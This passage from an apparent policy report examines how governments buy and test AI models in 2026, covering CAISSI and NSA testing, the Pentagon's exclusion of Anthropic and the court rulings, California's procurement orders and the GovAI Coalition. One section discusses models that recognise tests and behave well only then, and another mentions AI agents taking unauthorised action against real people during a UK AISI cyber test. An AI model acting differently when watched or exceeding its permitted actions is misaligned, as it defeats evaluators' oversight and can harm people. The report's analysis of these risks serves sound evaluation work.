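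In June, a week after President Trump signed the order on testing models before release, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. Testing continued internally. Value the Markets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* attributes the instruction to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

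By late October the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name followed the government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

That month Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, published the first test from its partnership with the office. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 expert-written chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models usually answered questions even when they had classified them as having a possible harmful use. Scale published these results itself, so they don't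 show that the office has resumed its own public reports.

DualChem also shows how an agency could choose the riskier product by ranking vendors on accuracy alone. A more accurate model gives more help with hazardous chemistry as well as useful chemistry, so the agency would need a second score for whether a model refuses the questions it should. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

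NIST began a separate programme in July, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models' performance on data that vendors can't get elsewhere (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The results could help an agency compare how well products work, but the programme doesn't test whether they are safe.

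### The classified benchmark

The June order gave the most consequential decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who uses a classified benchmark of hacking abilities to decide which models are "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role. The White House completed the framework for voluntary testing by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only cyber capabilities. A model that has gone through it may therefore never have faced a government test for bias, dangerous medical advice or help with biological weapons. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later in August the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part.

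Tillipman stresses that "covered" is a risk label for models capable enough to need special handling, not a seal of approval. A purchasing officer who mistook it for one would favour the models that are best at hacking. Taking part in the process does not prove that a vendor has good safeguards either.

The government shows the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has since declined to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

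Testers have good reasons to keep the questions secret. Published prompts and scoring rules would let vendors train for the test, and published attack methods could help criminals. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need questions that are new to the models, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. The NSA also relies on classified information about threats.

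Secrecy about the standard itself is harder to defend. Semafor noted that firms the White House hadn't briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to join. Critics quoted in a Fortune newsletter by Nolan (2026) warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Tillipman notes that a vendor can challenge the visible terms of a contract competition but not necessarily the benchmark behind them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes.

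Tillipman proposes publishing the method, accrediting assessors to apply it, and putting the classified details in an annex that the NSA contributes to. Similarly, learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check, but not the route. Publication wouldn't remove every dispute, since vendors argued for years about the Orange Book's published criteria. A public standard would also need worked examples and a way to appeal.

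Central testers have practical weaknesses too. A tester with only voluntary agreements can't require a vendor to give it access, whereas a buyer can make access a condition of sale. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). AISI had worked with the company before.

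A test can also become unavailable. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents took unauthorised action against real people during one of them. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations, having tightened internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. If a buyer had required vendors to pass such a test, either the vendors would have had to wait or the buyer would have had to waive its standard. A second accredited tester would reduce that risk.

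### When a model recognises the test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be unsafe in ordinary use, even if its vendor acted honestly.

A good purchasing test therefore becomes a poor one when unsafe models can recognise it. In the first example, 60 per cent of unsafe models failed. If two thirds of those failing models had recognised the test and behaved well during it, the pass rate for unsafe models would have risen from 40 to 80 per cent. The share of approved models that were safe would have fallen from 70 to 54 per cent, even with the same questions and pass mark.

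A second test may not help much. Two independent tests, each as good as the original, would raise the safe share to 85 per cent. But if a model recognises both, the second adds almost no information, however independent the assessor is.

Realistic tests can help an agency check whether a vendor's model meets the standard. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in simulated work as research assistants inside an AI company, and the models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. Those were older models, so the result may not hold for current ones. An agency could build similar tests from its own past cases, with personal details removed. It should also limit what a model can do in case the test is wrong, for instance by requiring an employee to approve payments.

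### When the vendor updates an approved model

An approval lapses when the vendor replaces the version that the assessor tested, and a new filter, instruction or tool can make the approval out of date even if the model stays the same. Hickok found that the main government website didn't list which models or versions xAI and OpenAI were supplying. An agency that doesn't know which version it has can't tell whether an earlier test still applies.

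If an approved model is safe and each monthly update has a 2 per cent chance of making it unsafe without anyone noticing, the chance that it is still safe after twelve updates is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. Fully testing every update, at $200,000 per test, would cost $2.4 million a year. If each test took 30 days, the agency would approve each version about when the next one arrived.

Short automatic tests at $10,000 each would cost $120,000 for the year. If they caught half of the harmful updates and the agency rejected those, the chance of ending the year with a safe model would rise to about 89 per cent. The agency could reserve the full test for a new underlying model, or for a change that lets the product do something new, such as send email or run code.

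The agency could instead keep using the approved version. That makes sense for a short project, but the agency may miss security fixes, and the vendor will eventually want to retire the old model. Other customers will also get the updates, so they can learn little from the agency's approval about the version they are using.

A contract should name the approved version of the model and its settings, and list the changes that end the approval. GSA's clause covers part of this by requiring notice within seven days of a material change that weakens safeguards. But the vendor will send notice only if it detects the change and judges it material. An agency can check for itself by running the same confidential questions every month through an ordinary staff account, which makes it hard for the vendor to treat the test differently. If the answers get worse and no notice has arrived, the agency has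 grounds to suspend the model and ask the vendor why.

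## Excluding a vendor: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government took its business away from Anthropic, then tried to make other companies do the same. Anthropic had refused a condition that would have removed limits on how the government could use its models. The dispute is the clearest test so far of a large buyer using exclusion against an AI vendor, and it is also a test of buying power used against a vendor's safeguards.

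### From contract to ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department also cleared the company for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin reviews both sides' emails and memos.

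Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for other customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two contractual limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services, which turned a demand on one vendor into a floor for all of them. (GSA's March draft contained a similar licence for civilian agencies.)

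Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's abilities and called the company's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As Lin later pointed out, that would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

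Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a social-media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

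The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said they were "very close".

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
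| Background | Defence purchasing law that grew out of concern in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Purchasing security law of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | On the appeals court's reading, any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
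| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Set aside, with appeals possible | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Neither designation alone could have supported everything Trump and Hegseth announced. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, explains that section 3252 covers purchasing by the Defense Department but not by other agencies.

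In the San Francisco case, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order that halted the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed its labels and cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. But on 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

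In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing before acting. The main evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in a four-page memo justifying the designation, had counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Lin also held that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. She did not dispute that the department could choose a different AI vendor.

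The Pentagon did not back down. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic.

The appeals court then upheld the second designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion. Katsas wrote that, under the 2018 law, a vendor can pose a risk by shaping a product so that it won't perform some function, whatever the vendor's motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't stay on an old version forever. The majority concluded that once Hegseth had identified that risk, he could cut ties with Anthropic completely without examining every use of Claude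 by every contractor.

Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. He accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. He held that the lack of advance notice had done no harm, because Anthropic received the department's evidence on 19 March, replied, and still failed to change Hegseth's mind in June.

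Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that the word covers deliberate, deceptive interference, not a vendor openly stating its restrictions and enforcing them honestly. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting Hegseth's demands and risking a designation.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition of risk. The rulings do conflict over why the government acted, since Lin saw its actions as punishment for speech and Katsas saw them as the result of a failed negotiation.

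On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its four arguments: the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unlimited power over contractors, excuses him from the notice that Congress required, gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive, and ignores the department's statements about Anthropic's ideology. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases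 since 2018.

### The Pentagon's case

The department's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws that govern the military, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If each vendor wrote its own list of forbidden uses, a commander using AI products from five vendors would have to follow five sets of private rules on top of the law. The department told the Associated Press that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

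The department also worried that an officer facing an incoming attack might have no time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to request one. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic put before the court, this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

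Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down in the middle of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the May hearing that unpredictable technology and a vendor the government doesn't trust might together justify finding a risk.

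Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor whose product is critical to a mission creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

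### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument was partly technical. A developer sees how its model fails in testing, and Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. An aircraft maker that refuses to certify a plane for speeds at which it knows the wing will crack is not taking over the air force.

The argument about surveillance is different because Claude might be quite good at it. Amodei objected that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully obtain many records about a person that reveal little until a model combines them, and a model can do that for millions of people. On this view, "all lawful uses" offers little protection until the law changes. The department could reply that Congress should fix the law and that a vendor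 has no special authority to decide how.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have done little to constrain the department or protect the public unless officials later changed their minds. Much of the dispute was therefore about who would have the final say in future.

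The claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war is the weakest part of the government's case. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test every new version before using it. By the time of the August ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

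That concession doesn't fully answer Katsas, because a test can miss a rare refusal and the next version may behave differently. But the same is true of every AI developer's models. If the ability to shape the next version is enough to make a vendor a supply-chain risk, the government could designate any AI developer, and in practice would choose the ones it trusts least.

Anthropic's constitutional claim is also open to question. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) calls the company's stance principled and even noble but argues, with some caveats, that refusing to let a customer use a product in certain ways is not itself speech. Lin's ruling rests more on Anthropic's public statements about the refusal and officials' reactions to them.

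The department had a strong case for buying from another vendor. Anthropic accepted this, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military switch. Stopping a contractor from using Claude in non-defence work is much harder to justify, because that use can't interrupt a military operation.

### How quickly agencies left

The president's post appeared on a Friday afternoon. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its shared AI platform, the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons ordered work using Anthropic's models to stop.

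No agency had to show that Claude had failed a test or breached a contract before excluding it. A shared platform also made exclusion easier, because GSA could withdraw Claude from many agencies at once.

The Defense Department wanted to exclude Anthropic but was among the slowest to stop using Claude. Claude was part of the department's classified systems, and the department's chief information officer allowed 180 days to remove it. Meanwhile, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, for defending computer networks. According to news reports that Lin cites, the Defense Department's National Security Agency began deploying Mythos in April.

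Anthropic's exclusion from civilian agencies was mostly temporary. After Lin's injunction, the agencies could buy Claude again, and by the autumn GSA was offering it to them at a discount. The government was arguing in court that Anthropic threatened its supply chain while promoting the company's products to other departments. Private customers could have found evidence both for and against the safety of relying on Claude.

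### The losses Anthropic claimed

In their March court declarations, Anthropic's executives listed individual deals as well as company-wide forecasts, according to The Standard.

| Business affected | Amount | What the executives said in March |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150m of recurring revenue | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500m of recurring revenue | Could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties |
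| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100m of expected sales | The partner had switched to a rival model |
| Talks with financial institutions | About $180m combined | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15m | Paused |
| A financial-technology company's contract | $10m, cut to $5m | The customer blamed the Pentagon "situation" |
| The whole business in 2026 | Multiple billions | Forecast |

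The individual deals total about $300 million, even if every disrupted negotiation failed. That is 15 per cent of a $2 billion loss, so the forecast depended mostly on what other customers might do later. Rao, the chief financial officer, said the figure accounted for how likely each customer was to interpret the government's ban as broadly as possible.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what its chief commercial officer called "deep fear, confusion and doubt". Axios' *AI policy's new power center* reports that the company's lawyer said at a hearing that at least 100 had asked to pause or cancel. Lin's ruling mentions only inquiries, which is the safer claim to use, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic lost those customers, since worried customers may well stay.

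Contractors had good reason to overreact. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in profit from Pentagon work, and Claude is worth $3 million a year more to it than the next-best model. The company should drop Claude everywhere if it thinks keeping the model adds more than a 3 per cent chance of losing the Pentagon's business. Lockheed Martin said within days that it would look to other providers and expected little disruption. Microsoft's lawyers studied the rule and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. A company with fewer lawyers might not have felt confident enough to reach the same conclusion.

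This fear gave the Pentagon much more leverage than its own spending did. At the time, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year. If it stood to lose only the $150 million tied to the department, accepting the Pentagon's term would have paid only if it drove away less than 0.8 per cent of the company's other sales. With $2 billion at stake, it would have paid unless it drove away about 12 per cent. (Both figures assume the same profit margin on all sales.)

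Hegseth's order could have done more damage if companies had followed it literally. Anthropic made nearly half its revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military.

### Why growth doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's quarterly revenue still grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026, but that doesn't show that the exclusion cost it nothing. If the dispute cost the company $2 billion, spread evenly over the second and third quarters, revenue would have grown 3.8-fold without that loss, and nobody could tell the difference from the totals.

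The harshest measures were also in force for only a month. Lin's injunction stopped the ban on contractors on 26 March, before many contractors would have had time to replace Claude. The growth that followed came under a partial exclusion, with one designation still in place and the widest order suspended. A vendor that lost in both courts might have had a very different year.

The dispute also brought in some customers. In the first week of March more than a million people a day signed up for Claude, which became the leading AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries, according to O'Brien and Toropin. If 3 per cent of seven million new users paid $20 a month, they would add about $50 million a year, a third of the revenue Anthropic expected to lose on defence contracts, though some would presumably have signed up anyway.

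Anthropic's later statements don't give a reliable total either. Reuters reported in September that the company put its lost business in the billions. A few days later, according to Business Standard, Reuters quoted a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" because of the government's actions. Neither is a neutral measurement, because a company has reason to stress its losses in court and a prospectus normally lists every risk that might matter. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) adds that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, which wouldn't appear as cancelled sales.

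A better estimate would compare customers that depend on the Pentagon with similar ones that don't, much as Simcoe and Toffel compared cities with and without a green-building rule. If the first group's spending grew more slowly after February, the difference would be a fair measure of the harm. Anthropic has the data for this comparison but hasn't published one.

### What rivals did

OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion that in effect replaced Claude with ChatGPT on classified military systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It later had to amend its agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In an internal note, Amodei attacked OpenAI's behaviour and called the deal's safety measures "safety theater". He later apologised for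 the note.

If the Pentagon accepted comparable protections from OpenAI, it can't have objected to limits as such. It may have cared more about who would interpret and enforce them, or about Anthropic's public campaign. The answer depends on the contract wording, which is unclear from public accounts.

Hegseth's January instruction applies to every vendor selling AI services to the department, so other vendors that won contracts afterwards presumably accepted the lawful-use term. He did not name the vendors he said had never objected.

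O'Brien and Toropin report no change to the general usage policy that covers OpenAI's other customers, and a vendor would hardly need to make one. Anthropic already had a separate policy for the military, so permitting more uses in one contract would have required new wording but perhaps no new model. Changing only the contract is the cheapest way to split a product line, and it leaves customers such as hospitals and schools with the stricter terms.

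Anthropic's exclusion gave rival companies an opening, but some of their employees opposed it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An AI company that depends on scarce researchers has to consider their reaction as well as its customers'.

### Selecting against a safeguard

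Suppose five developers sell to the Pentagon and one insists on limits of its own. Excluding that one cuts the share of suppliers with such limits from 20 per cent to zero, even though no developer has changed its policy. This kind of selection took the government about a week. Anthropic had also adapted, having already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. A buyer that wanted the opposite result could use the same method and exclude every vendor without limits.

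The dispute could continue to affect other vendors after it ends. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the September ruling troubling and warns of greater uncertainty for contractors. After the ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

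A developer deciding whether to keep a usage limit must now account for that reaction. If it sees a 10 per cent chance that the limit will lead to a designation, and a designation would cost it $2 billion of sales at a 40 per cent margin, the expected loss is $80 million. It will keep the limit only if customers, employees or its own principles make the limit worth more than that. A smaller developer that depends on defence work might not survive a designation.

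Giving in might not have protected Anthropic. The government told Lin that, whatever rights the contract gave the military, it would still have worried that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have prevented the exclusion. Yet the ultimatum had threatened exclusion only if Anthropic refused. A vendor that expects punishment either way has little reason to comply, and broad powers to end contracts, such as those in NSPM-11, create the same problem.

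A buyer that wants its vendors to keep safeguards could state in the solicitation which limits on use it will accept, and set an emergency procedure that doesn't depend on reaching the vendor by phone. Vendors with stricter limits could then decline to bid, and the buyer could choose someone else without threatening those vendors' other customers.

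## Combining with other buyers: states, contractors and companies

Few AI buyers have close to 5 per cent of the market, the threshold share in the model's starting case. A smaller buyer can still change vendors' behaviour if others adopt its standard. Other governments can copy it, contractors can pass it on to their suppliers, and companies may want the same protections for their own reasons. How much this helps depends on whether one product can satisfy all these buyers.

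### When buyer shares add up

In the starting case (a compliance cost of 2 per cent of revenue and a 40 per cent margin), a national government with 1 per cent of the market gets a fifth of vendors to comply. If states and cities with another 1 per cent, contractors with 2 per cent and private companies with 2 per cent accept the same test, the buyers together account for 6 per cent of the market and every vendor complies.

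Suppose the national government and its contractors require a model to answer a certain kind of request, while the other buyers require it to refuse. Each side has 3 per cent of the market. If each vendor can sell only one version, half will serve each side. Each vendor gains sales worth 6 per cent of average revenue and extra profit worth 2.4 per cent, which is more than the cost. Every vendor then meets one of the standards, but neither standard covers more than half the market.

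Many standards differ without contradicting each other. Two groups of buyers with 3 per cent each might want slightly different evidence. Meeting either standard might then cost 2 per cent of revenue, and meeting both only 2.5 per cent. In that case about 96 per cent of vendors will meet both, compared with 60 per cent for each if the two standards have nothing in common. Buyers can therefore get most of the benefit of a joint standard by sharing the expensive part, usually the testing, while keeping their own forms.

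An analyst adding up shares should count each dollar once. If a contractor spends $10 million on AI for government projects, that money belongs in the government's share or the contractor's, but not both.

### California's order

On 30 March 2026, a month after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on how California buys AI. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave two departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want to do business with the state. Vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards in three areas:

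- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
- harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance.

These conditions would mostly protect people other than the buyer, which is unusual in a purchasing standard. But they concern a vendor's policies, and a vendor with weak safeguards could describe those safeguards truthfully. The order doesn't settle whether the certifications would be a minimum requirement or a way to compare vendors. The Governor of California's announcement, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), refers to vetting companies partly on how they explain their safeguards, which suggests that the quality of the explanation could count.

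The recommendations were due on 28 July, but a search found no published version. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) notes that the order does not bind AI companies. If the state adopts the certifications, a vendor that lies in one could face a false-claims or fraud case.

California's power as a buyer depends on how much its agencies spend on AI, and the order gives no figure. Ropes & Gray expect the state's standards to work as national benchmarks, because it has the world's fourth-largest economy and is home to 33 of the top 50 AI companies. Neither fact shows how much AI the state government buys. An AI company based in San Francisco sells to the whole world, and the state government is one of its many customers.

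Another part of the order asks for reforms to keep the state from contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Relying on a court's finding means purchasing officers don't have to judge the vendor's conduct themselves. But a case can take years, and a vendor that settles may never face such a finding.

California's order also requires the state's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, the state will tell its agencies how to keep buying from the company. Ropes & Gray says many people read this as a response to the Anthropic dispute, but the order covers only "new designations", which may exclude the Pentagon's earlier one.

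Purchasing rules have a legal advantage over regulation. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override many state AI laws but leave states free to decide how they buy and use AI. California has nonetheless moved towards regulation. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) set a deadline of 1 May 2027 for criteria that independent organisations must meet before they can verify AI systems' safety. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

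If those recommendations become law, they will bind even developers that sell nothing to the state. A city or hospital elsewhere that can't test a model itself could require a report from one of the verification organisations, and the vendor could use the same report for every customer.

States also need people to enforce the standards they write. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) describes a survey in which many of the states' new AI leadership roles lacked staff, funding and authority.

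### Where federal and Californian demands conflict

Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) finds that state and federal policies are largely consistent on illegal content but may conflict on bias and discrimination. The firm wrote it in April, before GSA softened its AI clause. The table compares California's order with the later federal terms.

| Subject | California's order | Federal position | Can one product satisfy both? |
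|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Explain safeguards | Broadly the same aim | Yes |
| Bias | Explain how the vendor limits harmful bias | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity in GSA contracts; ideological neutrality in M-26-04 | Probably, unless California later specifies outputs |
| Surveillance | Explain protections against unlawful surveillance | Defense Department contracts must allow any lawful use | On paper, since both depend on what is lawful |
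| Supply-chain designations | The state may keep buying | The designating agency excludes the vendor | Yes; the dispute is about who may sell |

State and federal standards are most likely to conflict over bias. If a hiring tool tends to rank men above women with similar records, a Californian agency might expect the vendor to find and reduce the gap, while a federal official might see the adjusted ranking as a distortion. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump made this objection to Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said could force models to produce false results. A vendor could give each customer a different setting, but then neither government's standard would affect the product sold to the other.

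M-26-04 lets federal agencies ask vendors what they changed to comply with another government's "regulation". A condition in a California state contract arguably isn't a regulation, so a vendor might not have to mention it. The memo also lets agencies ask which training took place outside the United States, and in which country.

Different buyers' conditions are harder to meet separately when they apply to the company rather than to a product, because a vendor can sell two versions of a model but can't easily run two personnel policies. Tillipman notes that a federal certification regime aimed at diversity, equity and inclusion, which began in 2025, has already led to lawsuits. California's order doesn't cover vendors' diversity programmes, so it doesn't yet directly contradict the federal regime.

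### US cities that share a questionnaire

In 2023 the city of San José asked technology companies how their products handled privacy and data, and found them reluctant to answer. Other cities had the same problem. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, about 50 agencies met that November to form what became the GovAI Coalition. By 2026 the coalition had members in more than 900 agencies in several countries, and San José's council had voted to make it an independent non-profit, the trade publication Government Technology reported.

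The coalition writes templates that any public body can use. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) singled out two as critical for purchasing: a vendor questionnaire called the AI FactSheet and a set of standard contract clauses. The clauses require vendors to have a plan for AI incidents, fix problems and let the government monitor and audit performance.

Sharma and Adler (2024) argue for pooled purchasing in *The Power of the Collective Purse*. US state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases of all kinds in 2019, compared with $586 billion for the federal government. Members at first struggled to get vendors to complete the FactSheet when they asked individually, and had more success when they asked together. Vendors also benefit because they can answer one set of questions instead of a different set for each city.

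But the coalition's members buy separately, and much of their spending falls outside its terms. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study based on interviews with city employees, found that most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts of the templates they cared about most. Employees could often buy cheap tools with a purchasing card and accept the vendor's own terms. Cities also bought through other governments' existing contracts, a practice called "piggybacking", often without negotiating new conditions. Some departments bought AI without telling the city's technology staff.

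Because of these gaps, buyers with a large combined budget can account for only a small share of the market. If state and local bodies made up 2 per cent of the AI market, coalition members accounted for half of that, and 40 per cent of members' purchases used the shared terms, the standard would cover 0.4 per cent of the market. At a 40 per cent margin, every vendor would comply only if compliance cost no more than 0.16 per cent of revenue. For a vendor with $20 million of revenue, that is $32,000, which would cover filling in a questionnaire but probably not independent testing.

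*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors have used the coalition's FactSheet, a questionnaire with 23 open-ended questions. The study examined 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Governments wanted the answers to check for risks, while vendors often treated the form as marketing or as a chore with little risk. Many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need, and the coalition's review mainly checked that the form was complete.

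Vendors had reasons to be vague, since competitors can read a public FactSheet and a lawyer may later quote it. Kuehnert and colleagues still see the FactSheet as a useful start to a conversation between buyer and vendor, with independent tests or further questions to follow. A coalition could also let vendors give sensitive answers in confidence and score those answers for detail, so that buyers could use the FactSheet to compare vendors and not only to check that they meet a minimum requirement.

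All nine interviewees from vendors worked at firms with 200 employees or fewer, so their experience is weak evidence about whether cities can influence the large developers whose models such firms often use.

### Model clauses in Europe

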